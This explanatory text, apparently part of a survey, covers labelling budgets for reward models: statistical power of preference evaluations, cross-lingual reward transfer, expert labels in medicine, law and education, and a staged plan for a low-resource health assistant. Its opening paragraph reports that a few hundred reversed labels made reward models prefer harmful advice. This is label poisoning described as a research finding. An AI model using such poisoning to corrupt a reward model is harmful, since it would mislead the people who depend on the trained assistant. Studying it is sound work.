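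After ten training steps, or 160 pairs, the sound answer's average score lead in the Llama-based models had already fallen to 8 or 9 points, although these models still scored it higher in more than 90% of cases. Comparing score gaps on unrelated pairs before and after training can therefore give an earlier warning than comparing accuracy.

This result is compatible with the evidence that small sets of labels often teach too little, because the reward models could already distinguish sound advice from harmful advice and every label reversed that preference. Teaching an unfamiliar preference from inconsistent human labels is much harder. The reversal also had limits. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the Llama-based models preferred harmful answers only 17% and 37% of the time. The researchers ran most settings only once and did not train a policy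 on the altered rewards.

### How many comparisons an evaluation needs

Small budgets often cover training labels but not the comparisons needed to show that training worked. Suppose people compare a new policy's outputs with the old policy's $n$ times, and its true win rate is $p$. If the two policies were equally good, the observed win rate would vary around 50% with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$. At the usual 5% significance level, the team can claim an improvement only if the observed rate is above

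$$0.5 + 1.96\,\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}.$$

The observed rate actually varies around $p$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It has an 80% chance of being above $p - 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The test therefore has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, when these two values are equal. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2.$$

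For a 55% win rate, the numerator is about 1.40 and the denominator is 0.05, so squaring the fraction gives about 780 comparisons. A 60% win rate requires about 190. The earlier rule of $2.63/\delta^2$ gives higher numbers because its constant corresponds to 90% power.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed for 80% power | Chance of detecting it with 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | About 4,900 | 4% |
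| 55% | About 780 | 13% |
| 60% | About 190 | 46% |
| 65% | About 85 | 83% |
| 70% | About 47 | 98% |

With 100 comparisons, the new policy has to win at least 61 to pass an exact test. That sample is enough to confirm a large improvement, but a failed test is only weak evidence against a small one. If the policy wins 56, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 65%.

Some teams set a stricter rule. *SFT-TA* (2025) used 100 comparisons and required a win rate above 70% before claiming a reliable gain. The threshold protects against false claims, but a system with a true win rate of exactly 70% would pass less than half the time.

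Rater mistakes increase the number of comparisons an evaluation needs. If careful raters would prefer the new policy 60% of the time and random errors reverse a quarter of their choices, the observed win rate drops to 55%, and the evaluation needs about 780 comparisons instead of 190. This calculation assumes independent judgments, so 780 choices by one rater on 50 prompts would be weaker evidence than 780 independent ones. Checking the results repeatedly also makes false positives more likely. A team that tests after every 10% of its comparisons and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of finding a difference where none exists, instead of 5%.

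Measuring the benefit of more training labels can require even more labels for evaluation. In Stiennon et al., doubling the training data raised reward-model accuracy by about 1.1 points. If the models before and after the doubling disagree on 10% of test pairs, detecting that gain with 80% power takes about 6,500 labelled pairs. A project with 1,000 comparisons can't realistically tell whether its accuracy has plateaued.

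Many published evaluations are too small to reliably detect the differences they are meant to measure. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined human ratings in papers from a 2019 language-processing conference and found that 69% of experiments used 100 items or fewer. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimates that the chance of detecting a small but real difference between summarisation systems is only about 20% with 100 examples and 50% with 500. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) finds signs of the same problem in machine translation.

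A team should therefore decide how large an improvement would matter before dividing its budget. With 1,000 comparisons, reserving 780 to detect a 55% win rate leaves 220 for training. Reserving 190 leaves 810 for training, but the team will probably miss an improvement that gives a win rate below 60%.

### Failed projects that nobody reports

Small evaluations also distort the published record if teams report only their successes. Suppose 100 teams each develop a policy with a true win rate of 55% and test it with 100 comparisons. About 13 will get a significant result, which requires an observed win rate of at least 61%. The average observed win rate among those teams will be about 63%. If only they publish, readers will see an average advantage of about 13 points over 50%, when the true advantage is five.

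Reporting the best of three training runs would also raise a score by 3.7 points on average without any real improvement, given the standard deviation that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured.

Direct evidence of publication bias is weak. Card and colleagues checked whether smaller experiments reported larger effects, as selective publication would predict, and found only a slight tendency that was not statistically significant. Their survey covered language research in general, and nobody seems to have done the same for reward learning.

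The low label counts in published work come mostly from projects that succeeded. Chen and colleagues succeeded with 100 comparisons on a humanoid robot, which shows that 100 can be enough in their setting, but not how often projects with 100 comparisons succeed. Estimating that rate would also require data on failed projects, including how many labels and training runs each one used.

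## Specialist fields and languages with little data

A clinic, a court service or a community whose language has few written texts can usually start with a general reward model, which has already learned from a large collection of comparisons. The project first needs to test how well that model judges the project's own answers. Local experts can compare a hundred or so pairs of answers, and the team can count how often the model picks the same ones. A realistic target is the rate at which the experts agree with each other.

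If the model matches the experts about that often, the project can train its assistant with the existing reward model and needs expert labels mainly to check that the result is better and safe.

The model may instead rank most answers well but miss a few local requirements. For example, a court service may have to explain a procedure without advising either side. A few hundred to a few thousand comparisons may be enough here, because the model already recognises relevant and clear answers and only has to learn the local requirements. The comparisons have to include enough requests where those requirements matter, and a random sample may contain too few.

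A reward model may lack the knowledge to judge answers. If it can't read a language well enough to notice a wrong dose, for example, it may learn only a shortcut from comparisons, such as preferring longer answers. The assistant probably lacks the same knowledge, so both answers in a comparison may be wrong. Experts can supply that knowledge by writing correct answers or listing what a correct answer must contain. Comparisons become useful once the assistant produces some answers worth preferring, as Ibarz's team found with the game Montezuma's Revenge.

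### How well preferences transfer between languages

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated a standard English test of reward models into 23 languages. Average accuracy fell by 3% for language models asked to choose an answer, and by more than 8% for conventional reward models and models trained with DPO. Accuracy was much lower than average in some languages. A reward model based on Qwen 2 scored 75.5% in Portuguese but 60.5% in Greek, while GPT-4 Turbo scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language.

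Newer reward models do better. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested a Skywork-Reward-V2 model that had learned its preferences only from English, although its underlying language model had learned many languages. It averaged 88.2% across the 23 languages. They then used it to train two assistants without preference labels in the target languages. Each assistant wrote 64 answers to each translated prompt, and the researchers used the reward model's scores to select the chosen and rejected answers for DPO.

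The larger assistant, with 9 billion parameters, beat its starting version in all seven main languages, with win rates of 54% to 58%. It also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. But Zhang and colleagues used only language models, not speakers of the languages, to judge the answers. The smaller assistant's win rates were 56% to 66% with a judge from the same Qwen family as the reward model, but 47% to 55% with a judge from another company. Some of the gain may therefore reflect preferences that the reward model and the Qwen judge share.

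Transfer looks weaker on everyday preferences than on benchmark pairs, which usually have a clearly better answer. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) translated Reddit answers about law, science and general questions into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Its English-trained reward models matched readers' preferences 57% to 68% of the time, compared with 51% to 60% for the base model. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), a reward learned in English was right on 71% of English pairs, 69% of French pairs and 61% of Spanish pairs. Translating answers into English before scoring them was unreliable, probably because translation distorts them.

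A reward model can also rank answers correctly within a language while scoring all of them too high. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that evaluators score answers more leniently in languages with less data. If every answer in a language is overscored by the same amount, comparisons within that language are unaffected, but the error matters when a team uses one score threshold for every language or ranks answers in several languages together.

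None of this shows that a reward model accounts for local needs. Gureja's team removed prompts about concepts specific to English, and *Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that none of the team's 23 languages is low-resource. *IndoPref* (2025) argues that translated prompts may be less natural than questions people ask in their own language and may lack their context. Fluent speakers therefore wrote the prompts for its Indonesian data set and also made the comparisons.

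A model may lack a basic understanding of languages with very little text. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that every model it tested did better in English than in African languages on average. Zulu and Hausa were in the middle range, and Wolof was among the weakest. In *TukaBench* (2026), which tests responses to harmful prompts, a model judge's agreement with the majority of three native speakers ranged from 70.5% in Swahili to 47.8% in Yoruba for one assistant. Training in other languages may not fill such gaps. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), which studied reasoning rather than preferences, found that much of the benefit of training carried over between languages. Swahili and Telugu benefited less, and training in the language itself helped them more.

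A simple classification task can show whether a model represents a language poorly before a project pays for comparisons. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* trained linear probes to classify texts in African languages as positive or negative. Accuracy was above 70% for most languages and reached 84% for Mozambican Portuguese, but was only 58% to 60% for Amharic, which has its own script. Internal representations that barely separate positive from negative texts are unlikely to support harder judgments, such as those about medical advice.

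Teams often make up for scarce human judgments with translated or synthetic pairs. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a Hebrew model trained partly on 150,000 comparisons machine-translated from English. Its developers noticed that the model switched languages after reading a long search result in another language, so they added a few thousand synthetic pairs aimed at this fault and one other, far fewer than they used for general preferences. *AfriLangTutor* (2026) took its preferred answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and its rejected ones from small Llama and Gemma models. Training on such pairs can make a tutor sound more like Gemini, but it can't correct Gemini's mistakes about an African language.

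### What experts' judgments changed in medicine, law and education

Physicians often disagree with ordinary users about which medical answer is better. In *ClinAlign*, the largest of these medical projects, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 7,034 medical questions from public preference data and had three physicians relabel each pair of answers. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. The physicians matched the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time.

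If all the disagreement came from random errors, the earlier formula for agreement $a$, extended to raters with different error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, would show what each kind of label is worth:

$$2a-1=(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2).$$

The physicians' 70% agreement gives $1-2e=0.63$, so each of their labels is worth 0.40 of an error-free one. Each user's label is worth 0.10 to 0.19, so one physician's label is worth two to four users' labels. But the errors of users who consistently prefer a reassuring answer will not average out, so this estimate overstates the value of users' labels.

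After the physicians compared each pair of answers, GPT-5.1 drafted a list of criteria explaining the majority's choice. One physician suggested corrections and another checked them, and they approved three-quarters of the lists in the first round. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on this material raised its score on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, from 5.2% to 22.9%. The benchmark also scores answers against written criteria, which may favour a model trained on such criteria. The result doesn't show what training on the comparisons alone would have achieved.

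The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, at $24 an hour. Each question took about 5.4 minutes and cost about $2.16, covering three labels and at least two reviews, or roughly a minute per step. Other projects may not find physicians who work that fast or for that price. To spread the cost over more questions, the researchers condensed the criteria into 119 general principles, which GPT-5.1 used to write criteria for another 16,872 questions without a physician.

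*ProMedical* (2026) argues for recording criteria in medicine because a choice alone doesn't show how the rater weighed safety against helpfulness. Legal projects use a similar method. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), legal annotators first wrote criteria for each question. Rules or a language model scored the answers against these criteria, and the team kept pairs whose scores differed by at least 10%. A person then checked each pair. The minimum gap makes the test cleaner but excludes close calls on which lawyers might disagree.

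*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used language models to supply the labels. Four of them agreed almost perfectly on whether a response had answered the question. They agreed 84.3% of the time on whether the answer was faithful to its sources, but would have agreed 74.7% of the time by chance, giving a kappa of 0.379. Few of these disagreements reversed the preference in a training pair. However, agreement among models can't establish that a lawyer would accept the labels, and legal projects most need experts to check faithfulness to sources.

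In education, teachers have mostly judged finished systems. In *Sherpa* (2026), 96 high-school teachers made 960 judgments on 320 pairs of tutoring responses. Excluding ties, they preferred the trained tutor to its base model 79.6% of the time. A fraction of the judgments would have been enough to detect an advantage that large. The teachers also preferred the trained tutor on the two teaching styles, out of four tested, that had not appeared in training. A smaller project, *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), found that annotators split on borderline pairs because they held different views of good teaching.

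### Demonstrations or comparisons

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) tested how to divide a fixed number of labels between demonstrations and comparisons. It reports over 1,000 training experiments on summarisation, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics, each using between 100 and 20,000 examples. Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, a larger share of comparisons worked better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations.

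Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often gave an answer with no working, and it did not learn the required step-by-step format from comparisons. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before using comparisons solved this and raised mathematics scores by 15% to 20%. Raghavendra and colleagues cite prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, but those are for ordinary tasks. A specialist may need far longer to write an answer than to choose between two.

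In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (September 2026) extended this work to models of up to 14 billion parameters. With budgets below 5,000 examples, results were noisy and sometimes got worse as data increased, so the best split kept changing. They excluded these budgets from their main analysis and cited Raghavendra's finding that small budgets favour demonstrations. From 5,000 to 15,000 examples, the exact split mattered much less. On most tasks, a range covering 55% to 75% of possible splits scored within 10% of the best.

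One suggested way to find a good split between demonstrations and comparisons is to try five splits on a small model and use the middle of the range that works. In tests, this put the larger model within 5% of its best score 94.3% of the time. The computing costs only about $2 for a search with 10,000 examples, but the search requires labels that a new project won't have. Testing both extremes at that budget takes 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, twice what the project planned to buy. The project would instead need public data from a similar task, which specialist fields and small languages often lack.

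Both studies started from models without assistant training, but demonstrations can harm a model that is already an assistant. When Zhang's team trained their assistants on translated demonstrations, scores on language tests fell in nearly every case, by up to 11.3 points. Training on pairs of the assistants' own answers never lowered scores by more than 1.3 points. Lyu's team trained an assistant on 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written to 3,000 health questions. Its score on those questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but it showed no lasting improvement on new ones. Machines translated or wrote the answers in these two experiments, so demonstrations by local experts might do better. A small project should therefore pay for demonstrations when its assistant can't yet produce acceptable answers, not just because its budget is small.

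### A plan for 3,000 comparisons

Suppose a health service wants an assistant that answers questions in a language with few written texts. It starts from a multilingual assistant and an existing reward model, and has three clinicians who speak the language. At three minutes per comparison and the $24 an hour that Lyu's team paid, 3,000 comparisons take 150 hours and cost $3,600.

| Stage | Comparisons | Result that should stop the project or change its course | What the step rests on |
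|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on agreement | 400 | Experts agree less than 60% of the time, or reject both answers in over half of the pairs | Evidence for measuring agreement, judgment for the two limits |
| Evaluation set | 600 | The existing reward model already matches the experts as often as they match each other | Evidence for the sample sizes, judgment that this is good enough |
| First training round | 1,200 | The reward model gains less than about 6 points, or the new assistant wins fewer than 115 of 200 comparisons | Evidence for the tests, judgment for the number of labels |
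| Second training round | 800 | The newer assistant does not beat the first-round version, or experts find a dangerous error | Some evidence for labelling fresh answers, judgment for the number |

In the pilot, all three experts judge the same 100 pairs, and a week later they repeat 100 of their 300 judgments. If they agree 70% of the time, the margin of error is about plus or minus 6.5 points. A much smaller overlap would make the estimate too imprecise to be of much use. In *MedSonor* (2026), a project on clinical audio, six physicians shared only 18 comparisons and agreed 59.6% of the time, with a 95% interval from 46.0% to 73.8%. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) has a sounder design, in which all ten physicians rated 200 randomly chosen answers and two raters judged each of the rest.

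At 70% agreement, the 1,200 comparisons in the first training round are equivalent to about 480 error-free ones if the errors are random. At 60%, they are equivalent to 240, which is why the plan includes a pause at that level. If the experts are also inconsistent with themselves, they need clearer criteria and a second small pilot. If each expert is consistent but they disagree with each other, the health service has to decide whose standard applies.

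The experts also mark any pair in which neither answer is acceptable. If they mark most pairs, the project should stop collecting comparisons and have the experts write answers instead. If each answer takes ten minutes to write, the time set aside for the first training round is enough for 360 answers. The project can then repeat the pilot with the improved assistant.

The evaluation set consists of 200 more pairs, chosen at random from questions that speakers of the language have asked, and 400 comparisons held back for testing the two trained assistants. The 200 new pairs and the pilot pairs give 300 pairs for testing reward models, and the team may not use any of them for training. If the existing reward model passes, the project can skip both training rounds and train the assistant with that model. It can then use about 780 of the 2,000 comparisons it saves to detect a win rate as low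 as 55%.

Otherwise, the first training round collects one judgment on each of 1,200 new pairs. The calculations on repeated votes favor new pairs over more votes on the same ones, since answers cost little to generate. As a judgment call, half of the pairs come from random questions and half from topics where the pilot showed local problems, such as when to travel to a distant hospital. The experts also mark the passage or omission that decided each choice. Marking took CH-Wang's annotators little extra time, and the marks might later help in writing criteria.

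The team fine-tunes the existing reward model on these labels and compares the old and new versions on the 300 test pairs. If the two disagree on 60 pairs, for example, the new version has to be right on at least 39 of them, a gain of six points overall, for the improvement to be statistically significant. The team should also check that the new version still strongly prefers sound advice to harmful advice on other subjects, since 1,000 narrow pairs were enough to damage Puri and Prakash's reward models. If either check fails, the team should go back to the existing reward model and use the experts' notes to write criteria.

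If the reward model passes, the team trains the assistant, and the experts compare it with the starting version on 200 questions. An assistant with a true win rate of 60% has about a 79% chance of reaching the required 115 wins. If it falls short, buying 800 more labels of the same kind probably won't help. The team should first read the losing answers to see whether they share a fault.

If the first training round succeeds, the team collects 800 comparisons of the new assistant's answers for the second round, mostly on questions where the experts still found problems. New labels like these helped Ziegler's summarisers and Christiano's game-playing models, but nobody has tested them in a project like this one. The team uses the last 200 comparisons to decide whether the second version replaces the first.

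A new assistant with a good win rate may still be unsafe to release, so during the final comparisons the experts should also check each of its 200 answers for dangerous errors. Even if they find none, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, because an assistant with that rate would produce 200 safe answers in a row about 5% of the time. At 1,000 questions a day, that rate would produce 15 dangerous answers. Questions about urgent symptoms and medicine doses therefore need a separate, larger check, and a nurse should answer them until the assistant passes it.
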